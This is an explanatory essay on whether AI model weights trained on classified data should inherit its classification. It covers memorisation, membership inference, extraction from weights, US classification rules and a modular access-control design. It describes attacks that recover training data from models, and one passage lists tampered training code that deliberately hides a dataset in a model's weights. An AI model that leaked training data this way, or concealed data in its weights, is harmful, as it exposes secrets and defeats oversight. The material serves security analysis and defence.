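# Should Model Weights Inherit the Security Classification of Their Training Data?

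## Security classification and what a trained model retains

A machine-learning model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights and the program that runs them has the model, and weights are as easy to copy as any other file. Governments, hospitals and companies now train models on data they must keep secret, and their security staff have to decide how to guard those models. Established rules cover the data, but it is less clear whether they should also cover the weights, because the file contains no readable documents but the model can sometimes reproduce parts of the documents it was trained on.

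Suppose a US agency takes a language model with public weights and trains it further on ten thousand Secret intelligence reports so that it can summarise new reports in the agency's usual style. The agency does this on a network accredited for Secret data. A colleague then asks to copy the weights, but not the reports, to an unclassified network where more people could use them. Would copying the weights release Secret information?

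The case is invented, but its parts are real. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret data. Running a model on such a network does not change its weights, so a report that a user pastes into a question leaves no trace in them. Training does change them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had until then allowed models to read classified data but not to be trained on it. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes how such training would work. Developers would first train the model on unclassified military text, then on "vast, curated libraries of classified data" inside a system with no internet connection. Finally, cleared analysts would correct its answers.

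US officials classify information by the harm its disclosure would do. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Choosing a level takes judgement, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes an Army general who in 2006 introduced a standard method for making "an objective decision about a subjective issue". A clearance is the government's decision to trust a person up to a given level, but the person must also need the particular information for their work, a rule called need-to-know. This system works well for paper reports, because an office can hand over one report and withhold the next, but it works badly for weights. If an agency trains a model on reports from two separate programmes, it cannot give an analyst only the part of the weights that belongs to one of them.

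### What training leaves in the weights

A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with real text and sums up the error in a single number, the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that followed in the text. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, changes every weight slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection of text, often more than once.

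Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a smaller, chosen set of data, starting from weights produced by an earlier round of training. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023), a study of data leaks from text-sorting models, notes that developers commonly do the first round on a large public dataset and the second on data with stricter privacy requirements. The agency did the same, using Secret reports for the second round. Apart from some randomness in the procedure, those reports account for the whole difference between the public weights and the agency's weights. Each report changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, so nobody can open the file and remove a single report.

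The same small training steps produce both general patterns and stored passages. Most of the text in ten thousand reports recurs, including headings, abbreviations and stock phrases for how confident an analyst is. The steps from many reports point the same way on this recurring text, so the model gets better at predicting reports in general, including reports that were not in the training data. But no general pattern predicts an informant's name that occurs in only one report. Training can lower the loss on that name only by making the words before it lead to it, which amounts to storing the passage. Researchers call this memorisation. In *Can we trust machine learned models to keep our secrets?* (2020), the British technology firm Roke wrote that a model tends to remember instead of generalising where the training data on some point is scarce.

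This is a problem for the agency because the rare details are often the ones that made a report Secret. The model file is also large enough to hold them. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, while ten thousand reports of a thousand words each come to about 60 megabytes of text. However, the weights also have to hold much else, and training does not store everything that would fit. The amount it does store varies a lot between models and can only be determined by measuring each one.

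### Two kinds of access and two kinds of leak

The agency could let outsiders use the model without giving them the weights. With query access, a person sends questions to the model and gets answers back. The agency can log the questions, block some of them, and shut the service down. With weight access, the person holds a copy of the weights, which Roke compared to having a program's source code. The holder can run the model without limit or supervision, train it further, and analyse the weights directly, and the agency cannot recall the copy. The request to move the weights to an unclassified network is therefore riskier than it may sound, since anyone who broke into that network could copy them.

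*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) describes networks that take the weights of other models as input and predict which categories of data those models were trained on. On fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method matched weights to a written description of the training data with 89.8% accuracy.

The other line is closer to the agency's situation. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) assumed an outsider who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning but none of the fine-tuning data. Their method searches a large collection of public text for the documents that match best. They then trained a model on those documents. It reached 80% accuracy at sorting news articles, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. In a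 second test, on a model fine-tuned on web documents, their method reduced perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3. The expert model scored 2.0.

Both results reveal what the training data was like without recovering any secret sentence, but for an intelligence agency the subject of its reports may itself be secret. By starting from public weights, the agency has also made it easy to compare the model before and after training, since every outsider already has the original weights.

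Recovering training data from a model is called extraction, whether it is done through the model's answers or its weights. In a well-known early case, researchers reconstructed an image of a person's face from a face-recognition system, using only the person's name and the system's confidence scores. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a paper on privacy and security in machine learning, reprints the image, which is rough but recognisably shows the same person.

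Membership inference yields less, because the attacker already holds a record and only estimates whether it was in the training data. It can still do harm. If a model was trained on the records of patients with one disease, showing that a person's record was among them shows that the person has the disease. Reza Shokri and colleagues tested the method on commercial prediction services using only query access. InfoQ, a software news site, gives their accuracy as 74% against Amazon's service and 94% against Google's. These services were not chatbots, so the figures should not be applied to language models. With classified data, the likely use would be to check whether a leaked document of doubtful origin is genuine, without extracting any new text. A method that is right three times in four would not settle that for one document, but it might add to other evidence.

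### The question before chatbots

Security agencies were working on this problem well before the public had chatbots. In December 2018 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, published a draft call for a programme called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems, or SAILS. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, IARPA wanted ways to build models that their makers could trust not to reveal sensitive training data. The call covered speech, text and images. It listed membership inference and model inversion, the kind of extraction behind the reconstructed face, and IARPA asked for defences against attackers with either kind of access. The defended models also had to stay accurate and fast. IARPA planned to start in November 2019, and Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* reported plans for four rounds of competition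 over 24 months.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme, had a list of the leaks by the following summer. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), in *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, a briefing given at Los Alamos, set out six of them:

- tampered training code hides the data in the model's parameters, which is another word for its weights
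- tampered training code adds artificial examples that carry the data, so that the finished model gives it back in its answers
- a text model memorises rare strings by accident and an outsider draws them out
- an outsider fills in the missing details of a training record, or reconstructs a typical one (attribute inference)
- an outsider confirms that a record was in the training data (membership inference)
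- an outsider builds a replica of the model from its answers, and uses the replica to learn more about the data (model stealing)

The two routes that rely on tampering deserve more attention than they usually get. Someone could use them to deliberately store a good part of a dataset in a model's weights, in a form that ordinary questioning would never reveal.

Kegelmeyer and colleagues also asked whether an owner could stop these leaks by keeping the weights and offering only query access. They concluded that it could not, because an outsider might reproduce the parameters from the answers. Their evidence was work in progress on decision trees, which are short lists of yes-or-no thresholds. They showed nothing comparable for a model with billions of weights, so the conclusion seems too strong for the agency's case. It is still a fair warning against assuming that query access prevents leaks.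 Their remedies included differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training). The briefing's outline called that part of the talk "A distressingly shallow set of ideas".

A few months later Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues explained that older data protection practices relied on the assumption that harm begins when somebody gets into the database. That assumption fails for a model because it may "subtly represent that data long after training", and people who never had access to the database can query the model or obtain a copy.

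In June 2020, Roke asked, "Should models inherit the policies of their training data?" It suggested that treating a model like its training data "may be prudent" unless an organisation can be certain that the information inside the model will stay confidential. Roke sells security services for such models, so it has some commercial interest in recommending caution, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

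### Labelling by source, by recovery and by capability

Roke would label weights by source, giving them the highest classification found in their training data. The UK Ministry of Defence has adopted this approach. Under *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), its policy on dependable AI, models developed with classified data "must assume at least the same classification". The ministry also tells staff to consider whether gathering so much data into one model calls for a higher classification than any single item had. Labelling by source resembles derivative classification in the US, where a new document takes the level of the most sensitive classified information in it.

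The best argument for labelling by source is that it requires no knowledge of what the weights contain. Nobody can yet inspect a large model and certify that it retains nothing from a given report, and a leaked copy cannot be recovered. The likely error is over-protection. One Secret report among a million public documents would make the whole model Secret and, on a strict reading, every later model built from it. The agency's summariser would stay where it is even if it had learned only house style. *Bridging the gap* (2025), a commentary in Nextgov, describes staff whose data sits on one network while the AI tool they need sits on a more secret one, in some cases because of what the tool was trained on. The commentary argues for products that connect such networks, but the problem it describes is plausible.

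Labelling by recovery classifies the weights by the protected information that someone can extract from them. It arguably fits the purpose of classification better, since classification exists to prevent damage from disclosure, and information that nobody can retrieve does no damage. Under this approach, the agency would give skilled testers full access to the weights and ask them to recover the reports. If they recovered only headings and abbreviations, the agency could move the file.

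A failed attempt to recover classified training data shows only that the testers' methods didn't work. The copy on the unclassified network could still leak the data to someone using a method invented later. Recovery is also hard to define. According to a publication from Wharton's Mack Institute, a model may base its answers on classified training data even when it doesn't recite that data, and testers who look only for matching passages would miss this. Recovery can also raise a model's classification. According to a blog post from Canisius University, a Secret-level model that gave an answer containing Top Secret information would itself become Top Secret, and staff would have to take it offline at once and begin wiping the machine. The post adds that this is an old problem, since managers of defence databases have long had to watch for users who could deduce classified facts from the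 data available to them.

Labelling by capability sets controls by what a model can do, regardless of where its training data came from. The strongest support for it comes from models that are sensitive although their training data was not. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues give the example of a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from the sound of their voices. Even perfect protection for the children in the training data would not protect other children whose voices the model could assess. The same problem arises when a model learns a dangerous skill from public sources, because neither of the other two labels would protect the model. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, set out five levels of security for model weights, treating them as valuable in their own right.

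Labelling models by capability can lead an agency to restrict a strong model that contains no secrets or release a weak one that contains some. The agency's summariser can do little that a public model cannot, so a test of its abilities would probably clear it for the unclassified network, even if training had stored an informant's name in it.

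## How United States classification rules apply to model weights

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed on 29 December 2009, sets the rules for classified information in the United States. It is still in force, and no later order is known to have amended or replaced it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from within the National Archives, applied the order in an August 2026 notice on appeals to the government's classification appeals panel (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's accompanying blog post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, cites the order as the source of the rules for all three levels.

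The order is older than today's language models, but its definitions are broad enough to cover them. It applies to information "regardless of its physical form or characteristics" that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. It defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium or method of recording, so a weights file is not exempt just because it is a list of numbers. If training stored an informant's name in the agency's weights, the file records that name. The name is still Secret there, even if the file is unmarked, because classified information keeps its level when markings are missing.

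The ownership condition excludes many models. A company's commercial model, built from data that the government never owned or controlled, falls outside the order even if the model is dangerous. Weights that a contractor trains for an agency meet the condition because they count as information produced for the government. The Atomic Energy Act sets separate rules for nuclear weapons data, and the order does not change them.

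### Derivative classification

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only an original classification authority can make it, meaning an official authorised in writing by the President, the Vice President, an agency head or another official designated by the President. The information must belong to a category listed in the order, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Other people who write or compile classified material use derivative classification, which needs no such authority. The order's definition covers anyone who takes existing classified information and includes it in new material, rewords it or produces it "in new form". That person must mark the result to match its source.

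On a broad reading of the definition, training generates the Secret reports in new form, so the agency's weights are Secret as soon as training ends. On a narrower reading, the definition applies only to the classified information in a document, not to everything in it. The text better supports the narrower reading, because authors of classified documents must mark which portions are classified, and somebody who reuses only an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report does not produce Secret text. A model has therefore incorporated information that the order protects if it learned the informant's name, but not if it learned only headings and abbreviations.

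The definition of derivative classification excludes duplication, since a copy keeps the classification of the original. A passage that a model has memorised is arguably a copy, while a paraphrase is a derivative, but both are Secret if the source is Secret.

The narrower reading is hard to apply to model weights. An analyst who writes a summary knows what she put in it and can mark it accordingly, but a developer who trains a model does not know what information ended up in the weights and cannot find out by reading them. The order has a procedure that would suit this developer: an employee or contractor without classification authority who produces something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which then has 30 days to decide. That is probably too short for a thorough attempt to extract training data from a large model,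 but the procedure at least gives the decision to someone authorized to make it.

Derivative classification would also bring paperwork requirements that are hard to apply to weights. A person who marks new material drawn from several sources must list those sources and carry forward the longest period of classification among them. For the agency's summariser, the list would include ten thousand reports. Most information can stay classified for up to 25 years, but information that would reveal a human source can stay classified for much longer, so one report about an informant could determine how long the entire weights file stays classified.

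The order also requires staff, where practicable, to put a small classified part of a document into a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate more widely. Weights usually can't be divided like that, but some fine-tuning methods leave the public weights unchanged and store all the adjustments in a small extra file. If the agency used one of these methods, the extra file would be the addendum and the public weights would stay public. The summariser would still need both files to work, so this would not help the colleague who wants to use it on an unclassified network.

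### Classification by compilation

A model can raise a classification problem even if every document it was trained on is unclassified. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not reveal and that meets the standards for classification. For example, delivery schedules, road closures and hotel bookings might each be harmless but together show where and when a secret exercise will take place.

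The Defense Department (DoD) tells its officials how to apply this rule in Manual 5200.45, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). In a classification guide, an original classification authority lists the sensitive facts about a programme and the classification level of each. The order defines a compilation as a collection of unclassified items, but DoD applies the same idea to items already classified, so several Secret facts may together become Top Secret. An original classification authority must make that decision and write it into the guide, so a security officer who is uneasy about a large model cannot raise its level on their own.

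DoD also tells these authorities not to classify information "merely because the compiled data represents a significant amount of information"; they must be able to explain the damage. The number of documents a model was trained on is therefore not, by itself, a reason to raise its classification. DoD's rule is stricter than the British instruction to consider whether gathering data into one model calls for a higher classification.

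Weights are an unusual compilation because they do not keep the compiled items separate. The purpose of the rule still fits, since a model trained on the schedules, closures and bookings might answer a question about the exercise that no single document answers. But if the documents together reveal the exercise, the collection already qualifies for classification before training. Officials would do better to check for compilation then, when they can still read the documents and remove some.

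### The rule for doubtful cases

Under the order, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Applied directly to weights, these rules would overturn the practice of labelling weights according to their training data. Nobody can say what the agency's weights contain, so the need to classify them would be in significant doubt and the file would have to be left unclassified.

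This argument applies the rule too broadly. The rule is part of the standards for classifying information, and it covers cases where an official knows what the information is but is unsure whether disclosing it would do harm. In the agency's case, officials have already decided that the informant's name is Secret. They are unsure only whether the weights contain it, which a rule about harm can't resolve. The order also presumes that information which still meets the standards needs continued protection.

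The rule is useful when the doubt is about harm. For example, an outsider might work out from the weights that the agency writes a lot about shipping. An official who seriously doubts that this would damage national security should not treat it as a reason to classify the weights. Nobody could enforce the rule in court, because the order creates no right to judicial review of it.

Over-classification does enough harm to explain the preference for openness. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI-aided classification in an October memo. Feinberg wrote that incorrect classifications slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". An earlier government notice about the same system described frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140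 million paper pages. In November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the volume of classified material was still growing. A defence researcher told Lawrence that over-classified information may never reach allies who need it. A model classified as Secret without good reason might not reach them either.

The order also penalizes staff who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of its rules. They face the same range of sanctions as staff who disclose classified information without authorization, from a reprimand to removal. An agency that classifies every model as Top Secret to be safe may therefore be violating the order.

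### The closest analogy: hardware

Manual 5200.45 has no rule for model weights, but its rule for hardware is a close analogy. DoD notes that a physical item can convey information as sensitive as words on paper. Officials may classify hardware if it "could be exploited to reveal classified information". They need not classify an item just because it is part of a classified product or effort.

Weights are more like a circuit than a report. Nobody reads a circuit, but an engineer with the right tools can take it apart and learn what it was built to do. The same reasoning leads to a rule close to labelling by recovery, under which the agency's weights would be classifiable if somebody could get Secret information out of them, but not merely because the agency trained them on a Secret network for a Secret project.

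Other parts of the hardware rule apply to model weights quite well. Officials cannot classify an unclassified commercial product, even when it is a critical part of a classified system, unless somebody has modified it to perform differently. Public weights that the agency downloads and runs unchanged would be such a product. Fine-tuning changes how the weights perform, so fine-tuned weights lose this protection, though they do not automatically become classified. The use of a product can also be sensitive when the product is not. DoD gives the example of common frequency-control circuits, whose link to a particular project reveals the secret. Similarly, the fact that a certain unit uses a certain public model might be Secret.

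DoD adds that staff can often confine the classified information about a piece of hardware to its documentation. For a model, the documentation would include the list of training documents, the test results and the instructions for its use. An agency might keep all of these Secret and still release the weights, if the weights did not reveal them.

The analogy is weakest on the phrase "could be exploited". DoD does not specify by whom, with what resources or how far in the future. Engineers can make a fair estimate for a circuit because they know what it contains and what instruments exist. There is no comparable agreement about what a skilled attacker could recover from weights, so two honest officials could apply the test to the same file and reach opposite answers.

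The manual also gives some support to labelling by capability. DoD advises authorities to ask what a system does better than anything like it, whether other countries have achieved the same, and how long the advantage will last. On these grounds, an authority could classify the weights of a government model for finding submarines, even if every recording in its training data was public. This would be an original classification, so the authority would have to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

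### Content and handling

An unclassified lunch menu saved on a Secret network is still unclassified, but nobody may copy it to the internet without review. Security staff generally treat a file from a classified network as classified at the network's level until somebody has reviewed it. This handling rule applies to the agency's weights whatever they contain, whereas classification is a decision about the content. If the weights hold nothing classified, the agency needs a review and an approved transfer but has no classification to lower. If an authority has classified the weights, it must lower their level before anyone moves them.

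The government's published guidance on AI deals mainly with how to handle classified information. In March 2026, ISOO (2026) issued a notice that bars staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for such information. It advises agencies to consult both classification and technical staff before allowing classified information on an AI system. The notice does not explain how to classify a trained model.

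The notice comes closest to addressing model weights when it describes what ISOO calls open AI systems, which may change their "internal parameters based on new information". Those parameters are the weights. A closed system stays the same until its developers change it. An open system on a Secret network could absorb Secret material from its users' questions, and the agency would then have a model trained on Secret data without anyone having decided to train one. ISOO does not draw this conclusion, but the risk is a good reason to prefer closed systems on Secret networks.

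DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), published in July, "does not delve into classification differences", except to say that systems for the most tightly controlled intelligence must follow existing policy. Under the guide, system owners should identify early which types of information a system will hold and how that information moves through its life cycle, which ought to establish where the training data came from. They must protect the system, its training data and its outputs.

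DoD also recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least every time its authorisation is renewed, to see whether the system should go into a different category. Such a review could catch aggregation, because if a model combined harmless inputs into something sensitive, the sensitive information would appear in its answers. But the category is an impact level, which measures how much harm a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The official who authorises the system decides whether to change the level, and need not be an original classification authority. A new impact level would not change the classification of the weights.

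No known public classification guide or oversight notice names model weights. As of 4 December 2026, the March notice was the only one on ISOO's list with artificial intelligence in its title, and no title mentioned weights. This is weak evidence that none exists, because DoD does not release its classification guides to the public even when they are unclassified. A guide may already exist for the training on classified data that The Decoder reported. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo directs agencies to guard frontier models, the most capable ones, from foreign adversaries, but an instruction to prevent theft does not set a classification level.

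### Who could lower the level

Suppose the agency has marked its weights Secret and the colleague still wants them on the unclassified network. Under the order, the official who made the original classification can lower it if still in the same post. That official's successor or supervisor can also lower it if they hold classification authority, and so can anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing. The developers who trained the model and the network's administrators cannot lower it.

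For weights with a derivative label, the training documents are the relevant originals. If the ten thousand reports came from six agencies, each agency has a say over its own information. The Director of National Intelligence can lower the classification level of information about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned, which might simplify matters. Foreign reports would complicate release because DoD regards the foreign government as the classification authority for whatever it supplied. A single allied report in the training data could therefore give that ally a veto over the model's release.

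The colleague can also challenge the classification. The order encourages legitimate holders of information to do so when they believe its classification is wrong. An impartial official or panel must be available to review the challenge, the agency may not retaliate, and the challenger can appeal to the same interagency panel that ISOO's August notice dealt with. A challenge would suit a case where somebody had marked the weights Secret out of habit. The colleague would still need some evidence that the weights contain nothing classified, and gathering it takes technical staff and full access to the file.

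The classification level may also fall over time. Classified records of permanent historical value generally lose their classification after 25 years. An agency cannot exempt information merely because of the type of record it is in, and must look at the content. It can delay declassification for up to five more years if the medium makes review unusually difficult or costly, as weights surely would.

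DoD suggests that authorities consider writing instructions for downgrading when they first classify something. An authority could do this for a model before training begins, and specify the tests that would justify a lower level. The classification guide would have to state an exact level, because DoD does not allow ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" or the phrase "at a minimum". An American guide therefore could not simply copy the British policy that a model takes "at least the same classification" as its training data.

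### A worked example

An agency might fine-tune a public model on a different set of 10,000 documents, of which 9,900 are unclassified, 95 are Secret and 5 are Top Secret, using a Top Secret network. The label on the resulting weights would then depend on which reading of the rules the agency adopts.

| Reading | Label for the weights | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a document restates it | Top Secret | Retraining without the 5 Top Secret documents |
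| Only classified information held in the weights counts | Unknown until tested | Tests for each classified passage |
| Hardware analogy | The highest level that somebody could recover | Tests by skilled attackers with the weights |
| Compilation | No change, unless an authority identifies a new and damaging association | A finding that the documents together reveal no such association |
| Doubt rule, taken at face value | Unclassified | Evidence that classified information is present |
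| Handling alone | Treated as Top Secret until reviewed | A review and an approved transfer |

A downgrade from Top Secret to Secret would be the easier one to justify, because only five documents contain Top Secret passages, and portion markings show which passages those are. Testers with the right clearances and full access to the weights could try to make the model complete those passages, paraphrase them or answer questions that depend on them. Paraphrases matter because restating classified information is enough for derivative classification.

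Watching the model in ordinary use would not be enough to rule out leaks. If testers ask 3,000 typical questions and see no leak, they can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below about one in a thousand. At 10,000 questions a day, that still allows up to ten leaks a day. The test also doesn't cover attackers, who would not ask typical questions.

The agency would learn more by training a second model in the same way on the other 9,995 documents and comparing how well each model predicts the Top Secret passages. If the first model does clearly better, it has retained something from the five documents. If the two do equally well, this test has found no trace of them, though a better test might.

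But once the second model exists, the agency might as well use it. The highest classification among its sources is Secret, and leaving out five Top Secret documents in ten thousand would hardly affect most of its answers. For a small fine-tuning run, retraining is probably easier than asking the owners of the Top Secret documents to agree to a downgrade. Retraining is much less attractive if the classified documents went into the expensive first round of training, or if they were the reason for training the model at all.

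Lowering the classification from Secret to Unclassified would require similarly testing all 95 Secret documents, or training a model on only the 9,900 unclassified ones. In either case, an authority should also check whether the unclassified documents reveal something new when combined.

If the agency keeps the original model, someone must still decide what the test results mean. The order sets the classification level by the damage that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause, which suggests that a remote possibility of recovery should not count, but no public rule specifies how remote it must be. Even if the tests recovered nothing, an authority would have to make that judgement and would be held responsible if someone later extracted one of the five documents.

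## The Pentagon plan to train language models on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan much like the invented example of the agency's summariser. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, AI companies would train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. They would train copies of their commercial models in secure data centres accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it rarely and only with a clearance. Before using any classified material, the Pentagon would test how well models performed after training on unclassified data.

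According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the likely appeal is that a model trained on secret records could answer questions more accurately about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of.

### What has happened since March

As of early December 2026, no known public source shows that training on classified data has begun. Most of the news has been about contracts and deployment. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on classified systems. In July, Senator Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released virtually no details of the contracts.

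In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) disclosed some details of older contracts, signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and worth up to $200 million each. It draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, and they allow the companies to receive benchmark datasets and briefings on military missions. These terms are limited evidence of training, because developers normally use benchmarks to test a model, and "refinement" could mean anything from better instructions to a new round of training.

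The Pentagon already uses government-adapted versions of commercial models for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department added two more models to GenAI.mil on 31 August. She later described the new models as government-tuned. They may be related to the unclassified trial in the March plan, but no public source connects them.

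Tuning can also change how a model behaves without teaching it classified information. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released to The Intercept included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the clause came from a draft and is not in the final agreement. Either way, a developer could train a model to refuse less often without using classified documents, so the label "military-tuned" reveals little about what the weights contain.

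### Reading a document and training on it

Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, is the usual way to let a model read secret documents without training on them. The documents stay in a database with ordinary access controls. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant documents among those she is allowed to open and adds them to the model's input along with her question. The model answers from that text, and its weights do not change.

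Administrators can therefore check access document by document, each time somebody asks a question. If the analyst leaves a programme, they remove her permission and the next search skips that programme's reports. If a report turns out to be false, they delete it. The system still has security problems, but they are familiar and have known remedies. The search program must apply the permissions before it ranks anything, because even a message that it has hidden three results reveals that matching reports exist. The analyst's answer may restate Secret information and need marking, and the conversation log contains whatever text the program pasted in.

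Once the agency has trained a model on the reports, nobody can make that check, because every user's question runs through the same weights. An administrator can decide whether the analyst may use the model, but not which reports may influence her answer. A filter could block the informant's name if somebody thought to list it, but would probably miss a description that identified him just as well.

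### Leaks between colleagues

Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the main danger is information spreading within the Pentagon. A well-built classified environment should keep the training data away from the public internet and the AI company. But if many parts of the department share one model, people in one part could receive information the model learned from another part's documents. Fortune (2026) also reported concern that training could expose secrets to the wrong people.

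Mehta's argument is persuasive because such a leak needs no attacker. An analyst who works on shipping could ask an ordinary question about a port and get an answer that includes the name of an informant there. Nothing in the answer would show that the name came from a restricted report, so she might copy it into her own report, which goes to hundreds of readers. The department has long experience of isolating networks, but much less of controlling what its staff can learn from a shared model. Although this kind of leak is the most likely, a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could do far more harm, so the outer defences matter as much as before.

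A single classification label does not stop a model from leaking material to cleared colleagues who have no need to know it. Suppose the agency trains a model on Secret reports from programmes X and Y and labels the weights Secret. Two analysts both hold Secret clearances, but one needs only X and the other needs only Y. If those clearances are enough to use the model, each analyst can extract the other's material. Raising the label to Top Secret would not help, because many people with Top Secret clearances have no need to know about either programme.

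The agency could instead admit only people with access to every programme in the training data. That would be secure but leave very few users. If each of 1,000 analysts had an independent 50% chance of access to each of ten programmes, only about one would have access to all ten. Adding a programme makes the model more useful in principle but reduces the number of people who may use it.

### A separate module for each security domain

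Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, proposed a way for people with different permissions to share one system. They divide the training data D into m security domains, d₁ to dₘ, which could be programmes, projects or offices. A user's access policy, a, is the list of domains that the user may see. Write M_D(a, x) for the probabilities that a model trained on D assigns to all possible answers to question x under that policy. The model has information flow control if, for every question x:

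M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) whenever dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every domain j in a

Here D′ is any dataset that matches D in the domains the user may see, however much it differs elsewhere. If the agency replaced every report from programme Y with blank pages and retrained the system, an analyst with access only to X would have to get exactly the same probabilities as before. Computer scientists call this property non-interference, which was first defined in 1982. It is much stricter than a ban on reciting secret text, because a forbidden report may not make even one word of an answer slightly more likely.

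To meet the definition, Tiwari and colleagues start with a public model and leave its weights unchanged. For each domain, they train a small add-on, called an expert, only on that domain's data. In their tests with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each expert had about 14 million weights, compared with 117 million in the model.

A selection program chooses the most relevant experts, normally three, from those the user may access. If the user names the domain they are working in, the program looks up which permitted experts did best on sample text from that domain. Otherwise, it turns the start of the user's text into a list of numbers representing its subject and compares this with a similar list for each permitted domain. Many commercial models also divide their work among experts, but they learn how to choose between them from the whole training set. Tiwari and colleagues could not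 do that, because the choice of expert would then depend on data the user may not see.

The system then combines the three experts' predictions for the next token. It gives each expert a share of the vote:

wⱼ = pⱼ(text so far) / Σ pᵢ(text so far)

The sum runs over the chosen experts, and pⱼ is the probability that expert j gave to the text up to that point. An expert that has predicted the text well so far gets a larger share.

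### Gains and costs

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on public data that they treated as if it were restricted. The domains were 50 Reddit forums for GPT-2, ranging from about 19,000 to 500 million tokens, and 79 code repositories for OPT, a second language model. The researchers drew hundreds of access policies at random and compared the design's perplexity with that of the same model trained only on public data.

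| Test | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Reddit, user may see 1 domain | 11.5% on average |
| Reddit, user may see all 50 domains | about 38% |
| Reddit, one model trained on everything, no access control | 48% |
| Code, user may see all domains | 44–62%, depending on the language |
| Code, one model trained on everything, no access control | roughly 75% |

So the modules kept most of the benefit of training on restricted data. Users with access to few domains gained little, but mostly not because of the modular design. They also gained less than other users when the researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each of 50 access policies, on all the data that the policy allowed.

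Another result matters for need-to-know. When users could see many domains but not the one their text came from, the greatest improvement in perplexity was only slightly smaller than when they could see it, because the other experts made up for most of the missing one. An analyst kept out of programme Y might therefore lose little help with style and vocabulary. But the result does not show that she could do without the facts in Y's reports, because perplexity is an average over all the words in a text and one informant's name hardly affects it. If she could work out those facts from other domains, the access control would have failed.

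The system added at most 1.9% to the time users waited and about 13% to the memory needed on each graphics processor. These figures understate the computing power it needs, because the three experts ran side by side on three processors. Merging the experts into one before running them avoids the extra computation, but in the Reddit test it reduced the improvement from 38% to 29%.

### Limits of the modular design

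GPT-2 and OPT are tiny and outdated by 2026 standards. The proof of non-interference does not depend on model size, so it should carry over to larger models. The gains might not carry over, because a stronger public model may already handle much of what a small add-on would teach it. Tiwari and colleagues also note that the system chooses experts less well when a user jumps between subjects without naming a domain.

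The agency would have to sort its reports into domains before training, and some will not fit into just one. A report on an operation that involves both X and Y needs a domain of its own, open only to people with access to both. The guarantee also depends on correct sorting. If a report names Y's informant but somebody files it under X, the system will treat the name as X's information and may give it to anyone with access to X.

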